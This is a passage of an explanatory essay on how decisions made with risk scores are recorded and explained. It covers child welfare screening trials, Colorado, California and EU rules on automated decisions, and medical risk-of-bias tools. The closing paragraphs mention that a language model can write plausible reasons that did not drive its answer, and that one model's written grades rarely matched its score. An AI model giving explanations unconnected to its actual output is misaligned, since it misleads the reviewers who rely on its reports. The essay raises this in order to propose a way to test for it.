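Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant statistical link between scores and decisions, but this is weak evidence. Their estimate is compatible with a 10-point higher score lowering the odds of an investigation by about 60% or raising them by about 80%. Even a clear link wouldn't have proved that scores influenced decisions, because the same family history could have affected both. The transcripts are better evidence, though they cover only one county and an early version of the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

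So few people may have changed their minds partly because Douglas County's teams had already stated a view in front of colleagues when they opened the score, and because the score didn't set a default decision.

### Effects on children

The best evidence that such a tool can help children comes from Grimon and Mills's randomized trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Software randomly decided whether teams could see a household's scores, and the researchers followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, but the overall rate of investigation didn't change.

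Hospital records avoid the main weakness of using removal as an outcome, because the agency decides which children are removed but not which are injured. Still, the statistical evidence is less secure than it looks from the 21% figure alone. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not the index.

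Teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, but they didn't investigate children with high scores more often. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' written notes that the score summarized the family's past, so teams could pay more attention to recent changes. If so, a score can improve decisions even when teams don't follow it.

In Northampton County, supervisors acted on the scores more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized access to scores for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Later reports are a less independent measure than injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family callers would report. If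 developers train a model to predict removal using data from a county where high scores lead to more removals, those scores will have helped produce the outcome the model is trained to predict.

The evaluations of Allegheny's tool compare periods before and after the county began using it. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) found that removals within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 percentage points, but it couldn't separate the tool's effect from the effects of policy changes or the pandemic. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) estimates that the tool narrowed the gap in removals between Black and White children by 1.7 percentage points, or about 48%. Two of the three researchers on that paper helped develop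 the tool.

### What a log of scores and decisions leaves out

Suppose a record holds a score of 19 and the decision "investigate". At least three different meetings could have produced it.

| | View before seeing the score | What the team did with the 19 | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Investigate | Took it as confirmation | 19, investigate |
| Deference | Don't investigate | Changed its decision | 19, investigate |
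| Disregard | Investigate, because of an injury | Paid no attention to it | 19, investigate |

If teams recorded their initial decision before seeing the score, a reader could tell when they had deferred to it. But when a team kept its initial decision, the reader still couldn't tell whether it had agreed with the score or disregarded it. That would require notes of the discussion, and in Douglas County the discussion was sometimes only a remark that the score made sense.

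When a record shows a score of 19 and the decision "don't investigate," a reader also can't tell whether the team considered the score and concluded that it reflected old problems, or never opened it. Allegheny's 2019 rules required supervisors to give written reasons for overriding a high-risk default, but mentioned no such requirement for accepting one. Files kept under those rules therefore explain why supervisors overrode the default, but not why they accepted it, even though they may have deferred to the tool.

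Combining many log entries can help estimate the tool's average effect, but it can't explain a single decision. After Allegheny County adopted its tool, staff investigated 71 of every 100 reports whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, compared with 58 before. If the reports were otherwise similar, the tool accounts for about 13 extra investigations per 100, but the log doesn't identify which families were investigated because of it. A randomized trial has the same limit.

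The record also has to keep the score that staff saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault only because the displayed scores had been kept, since nobody could recreate them afterward. If the county had replaced them with corrected scores, a screener who saw a 6 and investigated anyway might look like someone who had followed an 18. Even a correct score can be misleading. Under the high-risk protocol, the screen showed only a label, so a recorded score of 19 wrongly suggests that the screener knew the number.

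## When the law treats a score as part of the decision

Under rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026, the state presumes that a score about a person influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it. When nobody can tell whether the score changed the decision, the burden of proof falls on whoever used it. European judges have gone further in one respect, ruling that producing a score can itself be the decision. People can learn a good deal from these rules about how someone used a score, but they are much less likely to learn about the judgment behind it.

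### Which scores Colorado's law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026, replacing a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

Software falls under the act only if its output "materially influences" one of these decisions, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Ranking or scoring people can count as affecting the outcome, as can anything else that meaningfully alters how someone makes the decision. Under that wording, a score could meet this test even if the decision would have been the same without it.

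The act exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. A recruiter who coded "good" as 3 and added up the columns would have no duties to applicants under the act, although the resulting 66.7 would hide the same kind of judgment as a score from a language model. Most of the act doesn't apply to health-care organizations covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers. The act probably doesn't cover a child welfare score like Douglas County's either, because an investigation isn't a service that a family is trying to get.

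### When the hiring manager has seen the score

Staney (2026) quotes the adopted rules in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, the presumption applies if the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process."

In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The state still presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it. The manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

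Several kinds of evidence can help an employer rebut the presumption:

- The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the score.
- They had enough time to do so.
- They had the authority to do so.
- They had the relevant expertise.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the software's output.

The presumption that a score influenced the decision will often be wrong in individual cases. The bail judge in Dane County and the caseworkers in Douglas County changed few decisions after seeing a score. The better argument for it is that the employer knows what the manager read and the applicant doesn't. If applicants had to prove that a score influenced a decision, they would need records that only the employer could have kept.

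The rebuttal evidence has a similar weakness, because it can show that a manager was able to judge independently but not that they did. The pathologists who gave up correct estimates also had the expertise, the authority and the tissue image. A grade recorded before the manager opened the score would be much stronger evidence, and the rules Staney quotes would not prevent an employer from offering one.

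Evidence of disagreement with the software is also hard to interpret. If a manager overrules a tool in five cases out of 100, the tool may be good or the manager may be careless. An employer could improve its position by overruling a few scores for no good reason. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the August draft applied the presumption only if the output was consistent with the final outcome. Under the adopted text, an employer can instead offer disagreement as evidence. This is an improvement because a score can influence a decision that goes against it. For example, a manager might interview a low-scoring candidate more harshly and then hire them on worse terms.

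The presumption determines whether the law covers the software, not whether the employer discriminated. An employer that rebuts it no longer has to inform the applicant or offer a review. So an employer with a thorough record of human judgment may never have to show that record to the applicant. The rule gives employers a reason to write down their judgments, but the attorney general is the one likely to read them.

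### What a rejected applicant can find out

If the software is covered, a rejection starts a series of deadlines. The table combines the act's requirements with the time limits Staney reports from the adopted rules.

| Event | Time limit | What the employer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 30 days | A plain description of the decision and the software's role, and an explanation of the applicant's rights |
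| Request for more information | 15 days | The software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used |
| Request for human review | 10 days to confirm, 45 days to finish | Reconsideration by a person, without AI assistance |

The act doesn't require the employer to disclose the score. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, did require disclosure if the score was among the main reasons for the decision. It also required specific reasons and a description of what any human reviewers did. In one of its examples, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores. The candidate would at least know how much the score counted, and could object that an hour-long interview should count for more than an automated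 assessment of a CV.

If a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit, the landlord may have to disclose that the tenant received a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage, based on their rental history and credit score. This tells the tenant which records to check. But the same explanation could accompany a score of 62, so it doesn't explain why the score was 82. The tenant also doesn't learn what the threshold was or how many tenants with similar scores damaged anything.

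Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, notes that under the August draft a company would break the rules if it couldn't explain how the software had influenced the decision. An employer using a product like Manatal, whose match scores weren't based on its written summaries, could have struggled to explain this. The department revised the draft before adopting the rules, so these provisions may have changed.

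An applicant can ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data, but the act doesn't require correction of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations." If the tenant's rental history includes someone else's eviction, the tenant can have that record corrected but has no right to have the score of 82 corrected. This is a reasonable limit for contestable judgments, but anyone who accepts the facts and disputes the score has to rely on human review.

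### What counts as a human review

The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. They must consider the available primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not default to the software's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it, though the developer can keep its code and model weights secret.

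This definition is better than "a human made the final decision" because it sends the reviewer back to the evidence. But a reviewer who has to understand the output will probably see the score, and may be anchored by it even without AI assistance. The act doesn't require the reviewer to grade the application before seeing the score, or to record a grade at all. An employer could therefore report "reviewed, decision unchanged" without recording whether the reviewer had reached the same judgment or just found no reason to change the decision.

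Employers have to offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable." According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft made an exception, reversing the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. Someone rejected for one of many similar jobs would have a weaker case for review.

Under the act, companies that use covered software must keep enough records to demonstrate compliance, such as version identifiers and lists of changes, for at least three years. A version identifier would show whether the same model scored two applicants. The act doesn't mention the grades behind a score or the reasons for them.

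### Adopted but not yet enforceable

The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, but Staney reports that they were still not final on December 3 and that a court order had put enforcement on hold. The order comes from a lawsuit by the AI company xAI and lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, says xAI sued in April over the earlier law, so it's less clear how the order applies to the new act. Both accounts still treat enforcement as suspended. The hold doesn't change the act's starting date.

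Even without the court order, enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation the attorney general considers fixable. Rejected applicants get no new right to sue. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

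Business groups objected to the scope and the timetable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption should be narrower and that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute. The Chamber wanted any duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules were published. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," which the Chamber considered too vague to plan around.

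AFSA, the lenders' trade group, made the more practical complaint that companies might have as little as two months to prepare. AFSA (2026) pointed out that human review requires qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a way to track the work. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) also objects that the act could cover routine financial processes already governed by federal laws. The timing objection is strong because, if companies have to assemble a review process in two months, many will probably produce a form with a box to tick.

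Civil-society groups wanted stronger rules. The privacy group EPIC submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the October hearing. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* presents a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, who asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what human reviewers actually considered. Those records would preserve more of the underlying judgment than disclosing the score would. Keeping them would be expensive for an employer with thousands of applicants, though a grade and one sentence on each criterion might be enough in most cases.

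### California's narrower test

California's rules for automated decisions start to apply on January 1, 2027. They cover software only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyze it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

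These conditions look much like Colorado's rebuttal evidence, but California does not presume that a score mattered because someone saw it. This difference matters when the same manager hires in both states.

| What the hiring manager does | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Studies work samples, interviews everyone and considers the score | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut this | Probably not covered |
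| Glances at each CV and keeps no notes | Presumed covered and hard to rebut | Depends on whether a glance counts as review and analysis |
| Hires the top-scoring candidate without looking further | Covered | Covered |

California also limits its rules to businesses above a certain size or those that trade heavily in personal data, while Colorado does not. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked Colorado to tighten its test, citing California's higher threshold.

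The objection is partly right, because Colorado's test can cover a score that made little difference. But employers can easily escape California's rules by adding a person to the process, and the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to think that a person's presence makes a decision independent. Colorado at least expects the employer to produce evidence.

Once software is covered, California gives people more information than Colorado's act does. They can ask for the output, the parameters that generated it, and an explanation of how the business used it. An applicant could learn that they scored 3.5 and which parameters produced that score, which brings them closer to the underlying judgment. California also requires businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

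An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses hiring software only to assess how well someone would perform, and the software "works for that purpose" without unlawful discrimination. This exception comes unusually close to a legal requirement of validity. An employer relying on it should need evidence that high scorers do the job better, which a similarity score alone can't provide.

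### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In Colorado and California, the main duties fall on the company that makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a different company produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, compares people with groups that have similar characteristics to estimate how likely they are to repay. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

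The argument mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If the only decision was the lender's, the rules for automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score. The lender could explain little either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

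In its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

A Colorado employer triggers the presumption by looking at one score, whereas a score's role under *SCHUFA* is easiest to establish from a pattern across many decisions. The court didn't specify what percentage of decisions must follow the score. If banks refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, they clearly draw strongly on it. It is less clear whether the same is true of a decision-maker who departs from the recommendation 30% of the time, as the judge in Dane County did.

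The reasoning in the SCHUFA case might extend to a hiring vendor whose customers automatically reject everyone who scores below a threshold. But SCHUFA calculated and sold its own scores, while a hiring vendor may argue that it only runs software on the employer's behalf, so a court could treat the two differently.

The ruling put the duty on the company that chose the factors and weights and is best able to explain them. It didn't settle how much the company has to explain.

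### The procedure actually applied

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her creditworthiness was insufficient according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, however, suggested that her creditworthiness was good.

The court ruled that people can ask for an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. By that standard, the CVSS equation alone would not adequately explain a 9.8. The eight grades behind the score would be much more useful.

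The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose the phone operator requires a score of 600 and a customer gets 590. The credit agency could tell the customer that the score would have been 615 if they had lived at their address for two years instead of two months. The customer would then know how close the decision was and which fact mattered. They could correct the fact if it is wrong, or argue that a recent move is weak evidence of whether someone will pay a phone bill.

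Such an explanation reveals more of the judgment than a list of data sources because it shows how much a fact counted, but it doesn't show why the agency gave the fact that weight. It works best when the inputs are separate facts and the same inputs always produce the same score. If a language model decides that an applicant "lacks depth," there may be no single fact to vary.

Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the request. A company that wants to protect them has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. In Colorado, a company can withhold a trade secret if it notifies the person, and the person can't sue under the act to challenge this.

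### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used for hiring and credit scoring. A system used for these purposes can sometimes avoid the classification if it doesn't materially influence decisions, a test that resembles Colorado's. Systems that profile people can't use this exception. A match score evaluates someone from their personal data, so a vendor would struggle to argue that it isn't profiling.

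Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the act lists what a log must contain, including the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It has no comparable list for hiring or credit. A hiring log might contain the time, the software version and a score of 78, but not the grades for writing and teamwork.

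Under Article 26, the organization using the system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is a sixth of Colorado's minimum, and an applicant who learns of a problem a year later may find that the log no longer exists. The organization must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Another part of the act contains an explicit warning about automation bias, but these articles don't require a reviewer to record a view before seeing the output.

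Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision" if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. The main elements of a hiring decision could include the grade for each criterion and the reasons for it. But an employer might argue that the main elements were a score of 58 and a threshold of 65, and the article's wording doesn't clearly rule that out.

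None of these duties is likely to help an applicant soon. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU who wants to know what produced a score of 58 has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the two court rulings.

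## Medicine's replacement of quality scores with recorded reasons

The laws in Colorado and the EU mostly don't require anyone to keep the grades and reasons behind a score. Some medical researchers have kept them by choice for more than 20 years. Their systematic reviews collect the trials of a treatment and often pool the results into one estimate in a meta-analysis. Flawed trials can distort that estimate, so reviewers judge how much to trust each trial. Many used to do this by giving trials points for quality. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews, now recommends that reviewers answer set questions about each result, write down the evidence for each answer, and give a rating in words.

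### Adding up quality points

The Jadad scale, one of the best-known quality scales, gives a trial up to two points for randomization, two for blinding (keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment), and one for accounting for patients who withdrew.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Used a random number table: 2 | Says "randomized" but gives no method: 1 |
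| Blinding | None: 0 | Double-blind, with identical pills: 2 |
| Withdrawals | Explains every withdrawal: 1 | Doesn't mention them: 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

Trial A's total is 3 whether the outcome is death or how much pain patients report, even though its lack of blinding is a serious problem for reported pain and matters much less for death.

The scale also gives no points for concealing the next assignment from the staff who enroll patients. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the old drug may hold back someone who seems to need the new one. Jüni, Altman and Egger (2001), in *Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials*, combined four studies of this problem. In trials with poor or unclear concealment, the odds ratios (a measure of the treatment's effect) were on average 30% more favorable to the treatment than in trials with adequate concealment.

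Reviewers often used the total as a threshold, and some still do. *Efficacy and safety of adding immune checkpoint inhibitors to standard chemotherapy*, a 2026 meta-analysis of cervical cancer trials, uses a modified Jadad scale that does cover concealment, and counts 0 to 3 points as low quality and 4 or more as high.

Other reviewers multiplied each trial's weight in the meta-analysis by its quality score. A trial that scored 40 out of 100 then counted as much as one that scored 80 with half as much data, as if 80 meant twice the quality. Jüni and colleagues found no statistical or empirical justification for this. Weighting by score also reduces a biased trial's influence without removing the bias.

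### Two heparins and 25 scales

Jüni had led an experiment, published in 1999, on how much the choice of scale matters. The team used 25 quality scales to score 17 trials that compared low-molecular-weight heparin with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. For each scale, they divided the trials into high and low quality and pooled the results of each group.

| What the pooled results showed | Number of scales |
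|---|---|
| No significant advantage for the low-molecular-weight drug in high-quality trials, but better protection in low-quality ones | 6 |
| An advantage in high-quality trials, but not in low-quality ones | 7 |
| Similar effects in both groups | 12 |

The estimated effect also depended on the quality scale. Among trials rated high-quality, the relative risk of a clot ranged from 0.63 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.90) on one scale to 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21) on another. A reviewer who relied only on high-quality trials could therefore have reported that low-molecular-weight heparin reduced the risk of a clot by 37% compared with standard heparin, or by 10%, a reduction that chance could explain.

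Across the 17 trials, the total scores had no significant association with the size of the effect. When the researchers looked at three features separately, allocation concealment and the handling of withdrawals showed no significant association either, but blinding of the people who assessed the outcome did. Trials whose assessors knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the benefit of low-molecular-weight heparin by 35% on average. With that average bias, a relative risk of 0.90 under blinded assessment would appear as about 0.59 under unblinded assessment.

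The interval around the 35% runs from 1% to 57%, so the size of the exaggeration is very uncertain. With only 17 trials, the results for concealment and withdrawals are also weak evidence that those features didn't matter.

### How a total hides the flaw that matters

A serious flaw may barely lower a trial's total quality score. Suppose a scale has ten one-point items, and only blinded assessment affects the result. A trial that lacks only blinded assessment would be biased but still score 9 and count as high quality, while an unbiased trial that fails five other items would score 5. Many real scales have this problem because they include items with little connection to bias, such as how the researchers presented their data.

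Flaws can also cancel each other out. Assessors who know which patients got the new drug may exaggerate its benefit, while patients in the comparison group who switch to the new drug make the benefit look smaller. If each flaw lowers a trial's score by one point, the estimates from trials that lost a point may be right on average even though each one is wrong.

In *Stratification by quality-induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials*, Stone, Gurunathan and colleagues reanalyzed the 25 scales and argued that the trouble comes instead from dividing trials by quality at all. Trials with large effects and trials with imprecise results both tend to rate as lower quality. Selecting trials by quality can therefore create a link between effect size and precision within each group that doesn't exist across all the trials. Similarly, if a college admits people who are good at either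 sport or exams, its weaker athletes will tend to be its better students, even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants.

Stone and colleagues got consistent results across the scales with a method that kept all the trials in one analysis. If they are right, replacing scores with ratings won't help reviewers who then pool only the trials with good ratings. But a total of 3 is still hard to interpret, and a reader still can't tell from it whether the assessors in a particular trial were blinded.

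### Assessing one trial with RoB 2

Cochrane's current risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials is RoB 2, released in 2019. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers first choose one result from a trial, because the same trial can give a trustworthy figure for deaths and a doubtful one for pain. They also decide whether to assess the effect of being offered a treatment or the effect of following it.

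Reviewers then answer "signalling questions" in five areas: randomization, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the rating, but the record shows whether the reviewer had firm evidence or made a judgment. Reviewers support each answer in a text box, preferably with a short quotation from the trial report.

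Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, mention a 1948 trial that works well as an example. Its investigators gave anticoagulants to heart attack patients admitted on odd dates and conventional treatment to those admitted on even dates. A reviewer might fill in the randomization questions like this:

| Question | Answer | Support |
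|---|---|---|
| Was the order of assignments random? | No | The treatment depended on the admission date |
| Was the next assignment concealed until the patient had enrolled? | No | Anyone with a calendar could predict it |
| Do differences between the groups suggest a problem? | Yes | 589 patients got anticoagulants and 442 didn't |

Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so doctors may have steered patients toward the odd dates. The tool proposes a rating of high risk, using rules that anyone can look up:

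| Was the next assignment concealed? | Other answers | Proposed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No sign of a non-random order or suspicious differences | Low risk |
| Yes | A non-random order or suspicious differences | Some concerns |
| No information | No sign of suspicious differences | Some concerns |
| No information | Suspicious differences | High risk |
| No | Any | High risk |

A scale that gave one point for each of the three questions would score some of these cases equally. A trial with a random order and balanced groups but no concealment would get two points, and so would a trial with a random order and concealment but suspicious differences between groups. RoB 2 rates the first "high risk" and the second "some concerns". Like the SSVC tables for software flaws, these rules work without assigning distances between grades.

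Reviewers can change the proposed rating if they give a reason. For example, they might decide that poor allocation concealment matters less because all the patients had a similar prognosis, so staff had little reason to steer particular patients into one treatment group.

The overall rating is the worst of the five area ratings, though reviewers may also choose "high" if several areas raise some concerns. This avoids adding the ratings together, but it requires "high risk" to mean the same in every area. Higgins and colleagues make that requirement explicit by telling reviewers to use "high" only for a problem serious enough to justify that rating for the whole result.

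RoB 2 also avoids some thresholds that look more exact than they are. Reviewers have traditionally treated less than 5% missing data as small and more than 20% as large. Higgins and colleagues describe a treatment group of 1,000 patients in which outcomes are missing for 100, or 10%. Of the other 900, 18 (2%) died. If 20 of the 100 with missing outcomes also died, the true death rate is 3.8%, nearly double. Reviewers therefore have to consider why data are missing as well as how much.

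Some evidence suggests that ratings of this kind reflect real differences between trials. *Risk of bias versus quality assessment of randomised controlled trials* tested the previous Cochrane tool in 2009 and found an average effect size of 0.52 in trials with high or unclear risk and 0.23 in trials with low risk. Bias would explain the larger effects, but the trials may also have differed in other ways. The ratings had little correlation with Jadad scores.

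### How GRADE moves between levels

RoB 2 rates one result from one trial. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates how confident reviewers can be in all the evidence on one outcome, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low.

Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (for example, trials in much younger patients), imprecision, and signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

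For the heparin trials, a reviewer might start with a rating of high, lower it one level because many assessors weren't blinded, and lower it another because the interval includes both a large benefit and none. A surgeon would learn little from the resulting "low" alone. Recording the two reasons makes the rating more informative for the surgeon and also lets researchers see that they need a larger trial with blinded assessors.

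Lowering the grade one level for each problem is still a kind of arithmetic on ordinal grades, since it treats serious bias and serious imprecision as equal. Unlike a quality score, though, the result appears next to the reasons for it, so a reader who thinks the bias should have lowered the grade two levels can say so.

The reasons don't always determine the rating, though. *Bleeding Risk of Central Venous Catheterization in Adults* includes a table that applies GRADE's reasons to individual studies. Two studies, from 2013 and 2022, have the same entries in all eight columns, including a serious risk of bias and a large effect, but the overall rating is low for one and moderate for the other. They may have started at different levels because they had different designs, but the table has no column for that.

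### Whether reviewers agree

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (2020), Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues had four reviewers independently assess one outcome from each of 70 trials. Agreement on the overall rating was 0.16 (1 is perfect), even lower than the 0.23 to 0.30 in the SSVC pilot. Agreement was highest on randomization (0.45) and lowest on departures from the planned treatment (0.04 when reviewers were judging the effect of being offered the treatment). Each assessment took 28 minutes on average.

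Reviewers' agreement on the overall rating is low partly because that rating is the worst of five, so a disagreement in one area can be enough to change it. If two reviewers agreed on each area 85% of the time, and agreement in one area were independent of agreement in the others, they would agree on all five only 44% of the time.

Detailed instructions seem to help. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) started with a practice round on five trials for a review of cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis. Agreement was −0.15, worse than chance, and each trial took almost three hours. The team then wrote instructions for answering the tool's questions in that review. The practice round and the instructions took about 40 hours.

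With the instructions, agreement was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, and the average time fell to 41 minutes per trial. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, and the last 11 trials may have been easier. At 0.42, people who had put a week's work into a common approach still disagreed a lot.

Ratings also vary between published reviews. *Inconsistencies in risk of bias scores* examined 38 studies of programs to help people return to work, all of which had received an overall rating in more than one review. Only five got the same rating every time, and another five were rated low, moderate and high risk in different reviews. This isn't a test of RoB 2, which has no "moderate" rating, and differences between the reviews' methods may explain some of the variation.

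A CVSS vector string shows which grade two people disagree about, and written reasons can also show why. Suppose a trial's investigators report only that staff used "sealed envelopes". One reviewer assumes the envelopes were opaque and numbered, and answers "probably yes" to whether allocation was concealed. Another answers "no information". Their written reasons show that they disagree about what to assume from the same two words, so they could settle the matter by writing to the investigators.

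### House rules

Review teams often resolve such differences by agreeing on how to interpret a question. D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, published some of the rules they used to assess 49 results from trials of remote therapy for alcohol and drug problems.

One rule covered people who dropped out, who the team thought had probably started drinking or using drugs again. A trial that counted them all as relapses could be rated low risk, because the team accepted this as evidence that missing data hadn't biased the result. A trial that used multiple imputation, which estimates missing outcomes from the available data, had to be rated high risk. The rule is sensible, but a reader could object that if more people leave the comparison group because they find it dull, counting them as relapses makes the therapy look better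 than it is.

Another rule was to answer "no" or "probably no" when a trial report gave no sign of departures from the planned treatment. D'Souza and colleagues explain that "no information" would have led to "some concerns", and they considered low risk more appropriate. That is uncomfortably close to choosing the rating first, like the CVSS user who picked a physical attack vector to get a low score. But the team published the rule and their reason for it, so readers can object.

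Most readers don't get this much detail. D'Souza and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 267 non-Cochrane reviews. Fewer than one in ten of the reviews presented a complete RoB 2 assessment, and about 82% rated whole trials instead of individual results.

*Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) argues that RoB 2 is too complicated and offers a simpler tool with six core items. For each item, reviewers first record what happened, such as whether patients were blinded, and then judge the resulting risk of bias. Separating these steps is useful because two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the risk.

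Simplicity has drawbacks, however. In early tests, four of five junior reviewers answered incorrectly when asked whether a trial had analyzed patients in their assigned groups. The developers dropped that item from the core list and covered part of the problem under missing data. Later testers answered the core items correctly, but an item that beginners find hard can still matter. For most items, reviewers also have to choose "definitely yes," "probably yes," "probably no" or "definitely no," so a guess made with no information can look the same as one based on weak evidence.

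### When software writes the reasons

These assessments take almost half an hour per result, which makes them a natural candidate for automation. Hirt et al. (2021) tested RobotReviewer, an automated tool that predates today's language models, on 190 trials that Cochrane reviewers had already assessed. Agreement was 0.60 on concealment, 0.52 on randomization, 0.43 on blinding of patients and staff, and 0.04 on blinding of the people who assessed the outcome. This last feature was the one that mattered in the heparin trials, and averaging the four figures would have hidden the tool's failure on it.

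A language model can fill in the whole RoB 2 form, with a quotation and an explanation for every answer. As with CVSS grades, one team's published ratings would be a poor standard for testing it, because experienced reviewers disagree so much. The published ratings may also have been in the model's training data. A better test would use new trials, have several teams answer each question, and check whether the model's answers were among those the teams considered reasonable.

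The explanations need a separate test, because a model can write a plausible reason that didn't influence its answer. If the form asks for the rating first, the written explanation can't affect it. Asking for the explanation first makes an effect possible but doesn't guarantee one. The small model that graded software flaws wrote out grades that rarely matched its score.

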